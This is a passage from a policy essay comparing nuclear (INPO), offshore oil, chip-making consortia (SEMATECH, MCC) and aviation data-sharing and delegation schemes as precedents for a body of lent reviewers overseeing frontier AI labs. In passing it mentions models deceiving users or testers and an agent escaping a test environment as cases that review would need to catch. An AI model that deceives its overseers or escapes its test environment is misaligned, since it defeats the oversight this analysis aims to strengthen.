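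In 2010 about 40% of sites were rated 1, 40 to 50% were rated 2, and 10 to 15% were rated 3 or 4. No site had been rated 5 since the late 1980s. One chief executive told researchers that the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other utilities sometimes offered to lend the poor performer staff to help it recover.

Embarrassment works here partly because the audience can tell a good excuse from a bad one and will suffer if the plant has an accident. The heads of three AI labs in a closed room could judge excuses just as well, but each might also be pleased that a competitor's launch was in trouble.

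### Who sees the reports

According to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, plant workers speak frankly to evaluators only if they trust INPO to use what they say privately and constructively. Members must therefore keep reports inside their own organisations and may not use what they learn to gain a competitive advantage. When INPO finds a lesson that other plants need, it circulates the lesson without naming the site. Members do not share power-market data or assessments of individual employees, and in 2007 they also kept some cost data private.

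Members also agree to avoid bringing INPO documents into litigation. This eases the fear of legal discovery described earlier, but only with respect to other members, because the agreement does not bind outsiders such as a neighbour injured in an accident. Courts have given some protection against public-records requests. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily and in confidence.

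In practice, the grades reach more people than the members' chief executives. The industry's insurer sees them, and in 2007 INPO encouraged plants to let NRC staff read their results on site. Employees hear about them too. In May 2021 a union branch, IBEW Local 97, announced on its website that the Nine Mile Point plant in New York was "currently graded as an INPO 2 plant". INPO has survived such leaks because a grade reveals little that a competitor could use, but a leaked review of an unreleased AI model could do much more harm.

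### The insurer and the regulator

INPO cannot fine a utility or close a reactor. Much of its financial leverage comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants and the cost of lost power. The spill commission reported that the insurer charged lower premiums for plants with top grades. The insurer also required each policyholder to belong to INPO or to show that it had arranged equally good oversight elsewhere. No utility had tried the second option, and a utility that left INPO could expect the insurer's board to discuss cancelling its cover.

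INPO can also suspend a member that refuses to fix a serious problem. It had never done so by 2007, when it noted that a suspended utility would struggle to get insurance. Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial plant has remained a member since INPO began.

INPO's reputation owes a great deal to a case in which the NRC used its power to close a reactor. From December 1984 INPO reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the utility still did too little. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, and said that INPO's concerns had prompted the order. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

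The commission presents Peach Bottom as the moment the industry learned that INPO had power. The case also shows the limits of private pressure, because INPO had applied it for more than two years before the government acted.

When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the utility, and it must make sure the NRC is informed if the utility fails to report the breach. Otherwise the two organisations keep their inspections separate. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, so a weak INPO review would not by itself leave a plant unexamined.

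The training of plant workers is an exception, because the NRC accepts the industry's accreditation as evidence that a utility meets the federal training rule. INPO evaluates the training programmes, but a separate board decides whether to accredit them. The board sits in panels of five, and at least three members must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The Standards Authority could copy this arrangement by having loaned experts gather the evidence and a panel with a majority of outsiders make the decision.

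### How much credit INPO deserves

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the power it could have produced running at full power all year, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, INPO reported that the median had risen above 91% and that most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and workplace accidents had each fallen by a factor of seven.

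These are INPO's own figures, and they don't isolate its contribution. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and plants make more money when they run more of the time, so owners had other reasons to improve. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with the members.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little scepticism and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. INPO's critics can point to the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid, although INPO had been reviewing American plants regularly for two decades. In its report on the incident, INPO blamed failings in the plant's safety culture, and it required every other plant to study the case.

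The record is better evidence that competing managers will keep lending people for decades than that the loans themselves made reactors safer.

### The Deepwater Horizon commission's proposal

In April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and the oil spill became the worst in American waters. By August Bill Reilly, one of the spill commission's chairmen, said the commission might propose an INPO for oil (Claims Journal, 2010). He wanted such a body to work alongside strong federal regulation.

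The commission's final report made the proposal in January 2011. It argued that oil companies were now in the same position as nuclear companies, since one operator's blowout could damage all of them, and that they could afford a shared inspector. It also argued that government inspectors would never match the industry's expertise, partly because the government could not match its salaries. Because offshore oil belongs to the public, the government could require companies that drill for it to join a safety institute.

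The commission knew that offshore oil would be harder. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling companies move between sites and keep introducing new equipment. The companies ranged from global giants to small independents. Their executives would want assurances that nobody would later base an antitrust claim on joint safety work. Michael Bromwich, head of the federal offshore regulator, warned that inspections might expose "technical and proprietary and confidential information" that companies would be reluctant to share.

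The commission nevertheless kept loaned reviewers in its design. The new institute's own staff would run audits with help from experts seconded from oil companies, and would protect proprietary information during the audits. The commission did not explain how they would protect it, which is the hardest part of the design. It suggested that companies report their audit scores to their boards and insurers, and that the institute start with the riskiest wells because it could not inspect everything at once.

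The commission was much firmer that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, should not run the safety institute. API writes technical standards for drilling but also lobbies the government, and it had long opposed stricter safety regulation. The commission concluded that the lobbying had compromised the standards. Industry officials told it that the safety standards had suffered, and one said they had come to express the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could already meet.

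Two pressures push an organisation like API in that direction. It works by consensus, so the companies that would have to spend the most on a tougher standard can hold it back. Also, if its lobbyists are telling Congress that a safety measure is impractical, its engineers can hardly publish a standard recommending it.

The danger was greater because federal rules borrowed API's work. In October 2010 the Interior Department wrote API's recommended practice for safety management into its own regulations, so a weak industry standard could become a weak legal requirement. (Federal aviation rules also lean on industry, through company engineers who approve designs on the regulator's behalf.)

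INPO avoids this conflict by not promoting nuclear power to the public, the press or legislators. A separate trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, does that work. The founders of the Standards Authority have published no comparable rule. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all lobby on AI legislation, and if the Authority lobbied for them, its judgement that a model was safe would be much harder to believe.

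### The Center for Offshore Safety

According to API (2020), the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. It placed the center inside API, against the commission's advice, and API still administered it more than a decade later, according to *Safety first, safety always* (Winter, 2022).

The Center supports a system of audits that the government made compulsory after the spill, but it does not send teams of borrowed engineers to inspect rivals' rigs. *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates* (Williams, 2015) explained that every operator in federal waters must run a safety and environmental management system (SEMS) and have it audited. A SEMS is a company's set of procedures for identifying hazards, training workers, managing changes and investigating accidents.

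Outside firms carry out the audits. The Center for Offshore Safety decides which firms are qualified, under an agreement with the offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). *Continual Improvement of SEMS Auditing*, the Center's 2020 slide deck, lists the audit protocol and other documents that the Center supplies. An operator whose audit goes well can apply for the Center's certificate. If the auditors find deficiencies, the operator sends BSEE a plan for correcting them.

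Using outside firms avoids many of the problems with secondment. Oil companies don't have to give up senior engineers for two years or let competitors' employees see their well designs. But the audits lose the benefits INPO gets from using peer reviewers. An auditor from a consulting firm may know the rules thoroughly but lack the experience of someone who was running a similar rig last month. Chief executives also don't have to explain bad results to each other, and engineers don't bring back better methods they learned while reviewing a competitor.

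API is also involved in almost every stage. It wrote the practice that the federal rule is based on, and its Center writes the audit protocol and approves the auditors. BSEE still has legal authority over the operators, so the arrangement is not pure self-regulation, but it is very far from the separation the commission wanted.

The Center shares safety lessons more widely than INPO does. Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016) quoted its director saying that non-members could also use its practices and technology. Companies also share information about some near misses through SafeOCS, a confidential federal reporting programme. But good practices and anonymous incident reports are the easiest to share, because they reveal little about any one company.

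In May 2016 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, called on the industry to set up an independent safety organisation with no advocacy role (*Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2016). The spill commission had asked for the same thing five years earlier. The Center's director replied that it already ran several of the programmes the Academies wanted. The director also said the Center would "love for everybody to be a member", whereas INPO had every operator as a member from the start.

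In 2020 the regulator, BSEE, reviewed the third round of audits. Its review, *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations based on analysis*, found that some operators had still not fully implemented their safety systems. BSEE wanted them to identify root causes, not just correct the individual faults that auditors had listed.

A second review by the National Academies, in 2023, was more favourable and counted the Center among the "strong, positive improvements" since the spill. It also found critical gaps in how the industry managed its members' shared risks. One gap, according to World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking*, was that the industry's measures of safety were still too crude to calculate its overall risk, so nobody could say with confidence how much safer offshore drilling had become.

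### Whether competition explains the difference

The common explanation for the contrast is partly true, but the history of both industries complicates it. On this account, nuclear utilities share because they rarely compete, while oil companies depend on technology that they hide from one another.

Before an accident in 1979 made them cooperate, American utilities shared very little with one another, even though most held regional monopolies. Rees reports that officials recalled each one behaving like an "island unto itself".

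Competition did not end the cooperation either. Several states opened their electricity markets from the late 1990s, and some nuclear operators now compete with each other to sell power. INPO reported in 2007 and again in 2025 that they still shared operating experience. INPO has an interest in saying so, but its staffing supports the claim. It had about 60 people on loan in both 2007 and January 2026, even though mergers and closures had left fewer companies to lend them.

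Oil companies can cooperate when they want to. Within three months of the blowout, four of the largest committed $1 billion to a joint company that would keep equipment ready to cap a runaway well. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the spill commission that "safety is not proprietary". Capping equipment stays in storage until it is needed, and sharing it reveals nothing about where a company plans to drill or how.

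A better explanation is how much a company's safety knowledge overlaps with the knowledge that wins it business. A nuclear operator can explain how it stopped a pump from failing without revealing its electricity prices. The explanation may save a competitor some money, but it won't take away the operator's customers. To judge whether a deepwater well is safe, an inspector has to look at its design and equipment, which may be exactly what the driller wants to hide.

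Nuclear power now offers a test of this explanation, because companies are designing new kinds of reactor and competing to sell them. Their designs are their main asset, and they are much warier of INPO than the utilities are, even though its staff and reputation are the same. Place told Gallier in January 2026 that INPO was drafting nondisclosure agreements with some of them "so we can have conversations with them". It had hardly spoken to others.

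| | Nuclear operators | Offshore oil companies | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | A few designs that change slowly | Varies by site and changes often | Changes within months |
| Overlap of safety knowledge and trade secrets | Small | Considerable | Large for training methods, smaller for incidents |
| Membership of the shared body | Every operator | Voluntary and incomplete | Three founders, with Meta outside |
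| Outside pressure to take part | Insurer and federal regulator | Federal audits, but no duty to join | None that requires membership |

When it comes to technology, frontier labs resemble the reactor developers and the oil companies. To explain why a model deceives its users, a reviewer may need to know the training methods that rivals most want. But a lab could describe how an agent escaped from a test environment, or how an intruder reached its servers, without revealing how to build a better model. INPO's practice of sharing lessons without naming who was involved would suit such reports, though in a body with only three members, the others could often guess which lab it was.

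A failure at one AI lab also hurts the other labs less than a nuclear accident hurts other operators. The June freeze on Anthropic's models caused some trouble for OpenAI too, but a business that loses access to one lab's model can switch to a competitor's within days, and the competitor profits. After Three Mile Island, no utility could expect to gain customers from the accident. A lab that expects to gain from a rival's failure has less reason to lend the people who could prevent it.

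## Rival chip makers that lent staff: SEMATECH and MCC

Oil drillers and designers of new reactors are wary of shared inspectors because an inspection could expose the technology they compete on. American chip makers had similar secrets in the late 1980s, yet 14 of them lent engineers to SEMATECH, a joint laboratory in Austin, Texas. SEMATECH was a research consortium, whose members paid for research together and shared the results. Neither SEMATECH nor the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an older Austin consortium, judged whether members' products were safe. SEMATECH is still a useful case because auditors and economists recorded in detail how direct rivals lent it staff.

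### Two hundred engineers on loan

Fourteen companies founded SEMATECH in August 1987, two years after Japan overtook the United States in chip production. They were AMD, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. The budget was about $200 million a year. The members had to provide at least half, and the Defense Department, which did not want American weapons to depend on foreign chips, contributed up to $100 million.

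Members lent SEMATECH employees, who were called assignees. According to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), there were 197 assignees in September 1989, and 181 of them worked in the operating divisions, where they filled 51% of the posts. That is an average of about 13 per member, compared with about three per member at INPO. Permanent employees usually did jobs such as law and finance.

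Assignees' share of the staff then grew. In March 1991 they held 212 of the 336 technical and management posts in the operating divisions, or 63%, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991). Each member company had sent between 2 and 38 people. Most assignments were for two years, though *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) gives a range of 6 to 30 months.

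Each member paid dues of 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with chip sales of $20 million would have paid 5%, and one with sales of $3 billion only 0.5%. Executives at smaller firms, such as Cypress Semiconductor, said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

The dues also largely determined how many engineers a member could send. Each company had therefore paid for its places at SEMATECH, and it wasted its own money if it sent a weak engineer. Assignees helped develop new manufacturing technology and then took it back to their employers, so a good engineer brought back more.

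SEMATECH also reimbursed the assignees' salaries. In the invented example earlier, pay was only a small part of the lender's cost. But SEMATECH's assignees brought technology back with them, which gave each lender a private benefit that the example left out.

### How good the assignees were

SEMATECH wanted people with 5 to 10 years of relevant experience who were among the top 10 to 15% in their field. It sent job descriptions to its member companies, read the CVs of applicants and interviewed those it liked. A senior assignee told GAO that his company screened seven applicants for each one it put forward.

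SEMATECH also promised not to hire an assignee permanently unless the member company agreed. Without that promise, members would have had good reason not to send their best engineers. An assignee who switched to SEMATECH's payroll would also have stopped bringing technology back to the company that sent them.

GAO randomly selected the files of 20 assignees to see how SEMATECH's managers had rated them in interviews. Ten had received at least one "outstanding" rating, and six had received nothing better than "acceptable". The other four files had no interview rating form because those assignees had arrived before SEMATECH started keeping the forms. Five of the six weaker candidates had joined in late 1988 or January 1989, when SEMATECH was expanding rapidly.

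These ratings suggest, though not strongly, that members were not just sending people they could spare. A candidate needed only one enthusiastic interviewer to be placed in the top group, and some of the interviewers were assignees themselves. SEMATECH rejected only a handful of applicants, either because the members had screened them well or because it could not be selective.

The executives GAO interviewed in 1991 were more positive. Five of the seven rated the assignees' quality as "high" or "very high", and the other two, who commented only on their own companies' people, also rated them highly. All seven thought that time at SEMATECH would make an assignee more valuable. The assignees largely agreed with the executives, who might be expected to praise a programme they had staffed. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) drew on interviews with 19 of the 79 assignees who had returned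 to their companies over the previous year. Almost all said they would go again, and 13 thought the assignment had been valuable for their careers.

Those 19 had all returned to their employers, but not every assignee did. By the end of June 1989, 41 assignees had left SEMATECH. Seventeen of them had been on temporary assignments or had belonged to a start-up team in California that did not want to move to Texas. Of the other 24, 12 finished their terms and went back, one went back early for a new job at his company, and three went back by agreement between SEMATECH and the members because they had not fitted in. The remaining eight retired or resigned from the companies that had sent them. The numbers are small and come from SEMATECH's first two years, but a frontier lab would notice that a third of those 24 people did not return to their employers.

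### How the work moved away from members' secrets

Making a chip in the 1980s took more than 100 steps, and a manufacturer could test the result only at the end. Much of a company's advantage came from its recipe for those steps and from its yield, the percentage of finished chips that worked, so two companies could buy the same machines and still have very different costs.

SEMATECH originally planned to develop whole manufacturing processes in its own factory. To save time, it started with chips that members already made. AT&T provided the technology for a memory chip, partly processed wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) and temporary staff from two of its sites. But AT&T regarded the process as proprietary, so SEMATECH could not give the other members the step-by-step data. Once SEMATECH's engineers had shown that they could make the chip, its chief operating officer saw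 no benefit to the members in raising the yield further, since they could not have the process data.

For the next stage, SEMATECH paid Hewlett-Packard to design test chips for the consortium, and the process data would go to every member. This avoided AT&T's problem, because no company already relied on those chips for a commercial advantage.

SEMATECH also found subjects that were less sensitive from the start. In November 1988 it taught more than 200 people from the member companies and the Defense Department how it had built its factory in 32 weeks instead of the usual two years. Six members planned to copy the design in their own plants. Chip makers did not sell factories, so this knowledge was useful to all of them and gave away little about their products.

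In May 1989 SEMATECH reorganised itself around projects to improve individual machines. Its chief operating officer explained that producing wafers from start to finish duplicated what the members already did. Rivals could work together on machines much more easily, because the suppliers sold them to everyone. If an etching machine kept breaking down, every customer wanted it fixed, and a company could help fix it without revealing the other steps in its process.

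Fear of disclosure was only part of the reason for this change. GAO attributes the change to a 1989 internal study, which found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. Those suppliers were in danger of going out of business, and the members did not want to depend on Japanese ones. AT&T's restriction shows why joint work on whole processes was disappointing, but the suppliers' weakness gave SEMATECH an urgent reason to change its focus. *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) similarly concludes that the original aims were hard to achieve and that the programme refocused on generic technology and the equipment industry.

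In 1989 SEMATECH spent less than $30 million on projects with equipment makers. In 1991 it spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on them, Irwin and Klenow report.

The new agenda had its own problems. SEMATECH's largest effort, which cost $145 million between 1988 and 1992 according to GAO, was to improve the machines that print circuit patterns onto wafers. Most of that work involved two suppliers. In 1991 both were behind schedule, and executives from the member companies doubted whether either would sell enough machines to compete with foreign manufacturers.

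LSI Logic and Micron withdrew in 1992 and Harris in 1993, all complaining that SEMATECH had strayed from its original programme of developing better chip processes and was giving money to equipment companies instead. SEMATECH had made cooperation easier by avoiding its members' secrets, but it had also given up the work that some of them had joined for.

### Who could use the results

A participation agreement signed by every member set out how SEMATECH would handle proprietary information and intellectual property. Members kept control of technology they had developed themselves, as AT&T's chip shows. SEMATECH licensed out what it learned through joint work, and at first it gave members a head start:

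- Only members could use SEMATECH's know-how for the first two years. After that, other American companies could license it for a nominal royalty.
- An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for one year.

SEMATECH meant these rules to reduce free-riding, but they angered non-members, and equipment makers disliked having to turn customers away. SEMATECH suspended the one-year ban in late 1991 and dropped the two-year exclusive licence. Members kept a right of first acceptance on machines SEMATECH had funded, which could get them the equipment six to nine months before anyone else.

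SEMATECH also could not sell chips, so members did not have to worry that it would use their knowledge to compete with them. It did not limit members' own research. It admitted only American-owned companies and turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988, but members could still form joint ventures with foreign firms.

### What the members gained

Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995), in *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*, used observation, interviews and archives to study how the rivals in SEMATECH learned to work together. They describe a confused beginning, then the growth of what they call a moral community, in which companies and individuals contributed to the industry without demanding an immediate return. AT&T's and IBM's early gifts of chip technology fit this description, although AT&T attached conditions. A study of a single consortium cannot show whether this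 goodwill caused the cooperation or grew because the companies were already benefiting from it.

The members also learned that some of their secrecy was pointless. Several told GAO that one of SEMATECH's most important benefits was a place to discuss manufacturing problems, and in many cases members discovered that they had been protecting similar trade secrets. A company cannot easily find this out alone, because it would have to reveal its secret to learn whether a rival already knew it. Engineers who work together every day can find out gradually, by noticing that they complain about the same faults.

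Irwin and Klenow tried to measure SEMATECH's effect on its members' research spending. They reasoned that members would spend more if the consortium committed them to research they would otherwise have skimped on because it also helped their competitors, and less if it mainly saved them from all doing the same experiments.

Irwin and Klenow used financial data for 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, including six of SEMATECH's 14 founders. Non-members' average research spending rose from 7.4% of sales before 1988 to 11.3% afterwards, while members' rose from 10.5% to 11.4%. Non-members included many young companies, which tend to spend heavily on research before they have much to sell. Irwin and Klenow therefore allowed for each company's age, its usual level of spending, its spending the year before and conditions across the industry that year.

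After these adjustments, membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a 1.4-point reduction, near the middle of that range, comes to about $300 million a year. Irwin and Klenow concluded that SEMATECH had mainly removed duplicated work.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Companies chose whether to join, and those that joined might have cut their spending anyway. The method compares members with non-members, so it would miss any effect SEMATECH had on both groups. The study found no clear effect on productivity, and a gain there would have been better evidence that the joint research was any good. The National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) called the effect small and only marginally significant, and raised other objections. "Marginally significant" seems a little harsh, since each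 of the main estimates is more than two and a half times its standard error (a measure of how far chance could move it). But the data include only six member companies, so a few unusual ones could have a large influence.

Cutting duplication is also less clearly a benefit in AI safety work than in chip making, where a company that repeats a rival's experiment has probably wasted its money. When two AI labs independently test a model for the same danger, the second test may catch a mistake in the first.

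### MCC and the staff its members could spare

MCC was founded before SEMATECH. *R&D Collaboration on Trial* (Gibson and Rogers, 1994) traces its history from a rocky start in 1982 under its first head, Admiral Bobby Inman. William Norris, the chief executive of the computer company Control Data, had brought the founding companies together, and they joined because they feared a Japanese government computing project. By 1993 MCC had 340 researchers, and it had spent $500 million of its members' money in its first decade, according to a summary of the book on the blog Nintil.

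By one common account, members offered MCC people they could spare, so its managers hired many of its researchers from outside. The earlier model of a firm choosing whom to lend would predict this. But the account is anecdotal and lacks the headcounts and interview ratings that GAO collected at SEMATECH, and the figure of 340 does not separate hired researchers from lent ones. The managers may also have judged the candidates too harshly, because they had their own reasons to prefer staff who answered only to them.

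Hiring from outside its member companies gave MCC control over the quality of its staff. MCC could choose from the whole labour market, and no member could recall a researcher when one of its own projects ran late. Outside hiring also removed much of the risk of leaks, because a researcher who had never worked for a member had no member's secrets to reveal and no employer to take other members' secrets back to.

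The difficulty was getting results to the companies that had paid for them. MCC obtained 117 patents in its first decade, licensed 182 technologies and published more than 2,400 technical reports. A member's engineers could learn from a report that a method worked, but the people who had spent two years making it work stayed in Austin. Five of the seven SEMATECH executives interviewed in 1991 thought assignees were the best way to move technology into their companies, and only one preferred written reports.

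Gibson, Smilor and Avery's *R&D consortia and technology transfer* (1989) examined how technology moved between MCC and people in its member companies, whose values differed from the consortium's. Transfer was also harder because MCC was supposed to take a long view while its members wanted quicker commercial returns, a tension noted in the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992). Lent researchers might therefore have struggled to interest their employers in some of MCC's work.

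MCC's preference for its own staff was closer to normal practice than SEMATECH's heavy use of loaned staff. Majewski's *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?* analysed contracts from joint research ventures registered under a 1984 law that eased their antitrust risk. Only 19 (15%) of the 128 ventures she grouped by type let scientists move between the companies' sites. In 56, the members paid a third party to do most of the research.

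Direct competitors were especially likely to use a third party and avoid exchanging staff. For an otherwise average venture, a typical increase in how closely the members competed raised the chance of outsourcing from 47% to nearly 72%. The sample may not be representative, because only about 15% of registered ventures had submitted their contracts, but it suggests that most rivals who want to split research costs prefer not to work in the same laboratory.

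### What a safety reviewer could copy

A review body could adopt SEMATECH's hiring rules almost unchanged. It could interview the labs' nominees, reject some of them, and promise not to hire the rest away from their labs. The promise matters more in AI, where a lab may fear losing a researcher permanently more than losing a year of their work. The labs would also have to give returning researchers good jobs. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer thought the positions assignees got afterwards would decide how their colleagues saw the programme.

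The body could also give lent researchers work that reveals little about any lab. They could write testing software, agree on how to describe an incident, or work out how many attempts a tester should make before concluding that a model lacks a skill. They could practice on a small model trained for the purpose, much as SEMATECH commissioned test chips that every member could study. This work would help all the labs, and the researchers could take what they learned home without being accused of theft.

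But a safety reviewer eventually has to examine a lab's real model, and may need to know how the lab trained it. SEMATECH could drop a subject that came too close to a member's secrets. A safety reviewer that did the same would skip the cases where review was most needed, such as a model that started deceiving its testers after a new kind of training.

AT&T's memory chip is SEMATECH's closest precedent for this situation. AT&T let SEMATECH work with its manufacturing process on condition that SEMATECH kept the details to itself. This undermined the research project, because the other members were paying for knowledge they could use. A safety review would still work under such a condition, because the other labs need only the verdict and perhaps a warning about the danger.

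The people who reach the verdict pose the harder problem. SEMATECH's assignees were supposed to take joint results back to their employers, as the members had agreed. A secondee reviewing a rival's model would learn things that belong to the rival alone, and on returning to their employer would risk contaminating its work with that information. SEMATECH's engineers also had no power to delay a competitor's product, so they had less reason than such a reviewer to slant their judgements.

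SEMATECH's way of rewarding members would not work well for an AI safety review body either. Early access to better machines is a fair return for paying dues, but giving members safety warnings first would leave non-members' users exposed, and showing them held-out tests early would defeat the tests' purpose.

A review body could therefore have lent researchers build the tools and permanent staff use them on unreleased models. That would combine SEMATECH's loans with MCC's outside hiring, but it would also create the reverse of MCC's problem. The permanent staff would need the labs' latest knowledge to interpret a strange result, and the lent researchers who had it would be building tools.

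## Aviation: pooled flight data and company engineers who act for the regulator

A lab that did not want to lend researchers to a review body could share its data instead, or have its own staff do the reviewing while they remain at the company. American aviation has tried both approaches. Competing airlines pool their flight records through a neutral holder, and engineers employed by manufacturers approve aircraft designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pooling hides each airline among dozens of others, but a pool of three labs could not provide the same anonymity. Delegation keeps the reviewers' knowledge current, but the company they review controls their careers.

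### From one flight to a shared finding

The data programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), began in 2007 as a joint project of the FAA and the industry. Airlines send their data to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government and does not compete with any airline. The FAA funds the programme, according to *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), an article from the business-aviation trade association NBAA.

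A pilot descending towards an airport may hear a cockpit alarm warning of high ground even though the aircraft is on its proper path. The aircraft's recorder stores height, speed and position, and the pilot can also report the alarm to a scheme that protects employees who admit mistakes.

The airline deletes the names of the crew and the company, then passes on both records under an agreement with MITRE. Details that could identify the flight, such as the aircraft's tail number, are removed before MITRE combines the records with radar tracks, weather and air traffic controllers' reports. Analysts can then reconstruct the flight without knowing whose it was.

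An executive board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions has to authorise each ASIAS analysis. The board receives the results and sends them to a joint safety team of government and industry. That team decides whether the airlines or the FAA should act, and ASIAS tracks whether the remedy works.

One early study examined terrain warnings in Northern California, after reports that false or overcautious ones had increased. Analysts used its findings to locate other parts of the country with frequent alerts, and the FAA developed a measure to reduce them, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. False alarms are dangerous because crews who hear them often may start to ignore real ones. A single airline would have seen only its own alarms and might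 have blamed its equipment or its pilots.

At first, airlines would contribute flight data only if it stayed on servers in their own data centres, according to a report to Congress (FAA, 2020). This made MITRE's tools less efficient, and the airlines later agreed to central storage once they trusted the programme. A frontier lab could similarly start by letting a review body run approved queries on the lab's own machines.

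ASIAS grew from 11 airlines in 2007 to 44 in 2013. DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) reported that by September 2020 ASIAS had data from 41 airlines, which covered 99% of air carrier operations by the FAA's estimate. The share of operations is the better measure of coverage, because mergers can lower the number of airlines. By September 2020 the pool held more than 31 million flight records and about 500,000 written safety reports.

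### What nobody may do with the data

Participants may use ASIAS data only to find and fix system-wide safety problems, and nobody may use it to punish an airline or a pilot. Removing airlines' names from the data largely prevents comparisons between named airlines, although the FAA's published principles do not separately ban them. An airline can log in and compare its own record with an average for similar carriers, but it cannot look up a particular competitor.

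The restrictions also apply to the FAA, which pays for the programme. In 2013 only about 70 accounts gave FAA staff access to the confidential data, and most of the inspectors who oversee airlines had never seen it. The auditors sent a questionnaire to all 893 inspectors and analysts at 26 randomly chosen offices, and 475 replied. Of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS, 74% thought seeing national trends would improve their oversight. The FAA had promised to give its safety staff trend data in 2010, then postponed the date to the end of 2015. The 2021 audit found that inspectors still did not have the data.

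The Washington Times (2013) reported that an FAA official, Clayton Foushee, defended the secrecy as necessary to get airlines to hand over information. Some evidence supports him. American and Delta once pulled out of the self-reporting scheme for employees over concerns that pilots would be punished, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. But the inspectors were asking for industry-wide trends, which can be shared without identifying anyone, so withholding them for more than a decade protected the airlines far more than anonymity required.

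Because the airlines volunteer their data, MITRE has to accept what they send. In 2013 one carrier was capturing only 60 to 75% of its flight data each month because it didn't have enough maintenance staff to download it. MITRE could point out such gaps and ask the airline to close them, but could not require it to.

MITRE (2023) writes that the programme "has been credited with helping" to improve commercial aviation safety dramatically. According to the 2013 audit, however, only five of the 76 safety measures that the joint team had identified since 2007 came about because of confidential ASIAS data. Those five may well be useful enough to justify the programme.

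### Fifteen thousand close encounters

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, uses ASIAS data to show that commercial aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in the 39 months before the crash.

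Most of these were not near-collisions, because pilots there often keep their distance by eye, which the radar data do not record. In 85 cases, though, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

A comparison with other airports would have made Reagan National look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Near Reagan National it issued 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. The rate was low partly because the system withholds these orders close to the ground, so the count left out low-altitude encounters, the most important danger there. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

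The FAA had two other systems that measured how close aircraft came to one another, but nobody routinely added up their results. FedScoop (2026) reported that the investigators found the FAA's air traffic arm had "multiple opportunities to identify the risk". In February, NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to create a public database of close encounters and to notify the parties promptly after events such as near misses.

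Confidentiality also limited the investigators, who could get only high-level, anonymous summaries of what pilots and controllers had reported to the protected schemes. Their access to other ASIAS data depends on an agreement with the ASIAS executive board. An AI review body that pooled incident reports would need to decide in advance what accident investigators could see, and to make someone responsible for looking through the pool when no member had asked a question.

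### Company engineers who sign for the government

A manufacturer must show the FAA that each new aircraft design meets the safety rules. The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees check much of the evidence and approve it on the agency's behalf. Boeing calls them authorized representatives.

Having company engineers act for the regulator avoids both of the losses that make AI labs reluctant to lend staff. The company keeps its engineers, who continue to work with colleagues and designs they know, and its competitors learn nothing from the review. The engineers' approvals still carry the government's authority.

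Boeing pays its representatives and decides on their promotions. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, but since 2009 it has authorised Boeing as a whole, and Boeing selects the representatives. The FAA can withdraw that authority at any time, and Boeing can end a representative's role by moving the person to another job.

### The evidence of pressure at Boeing

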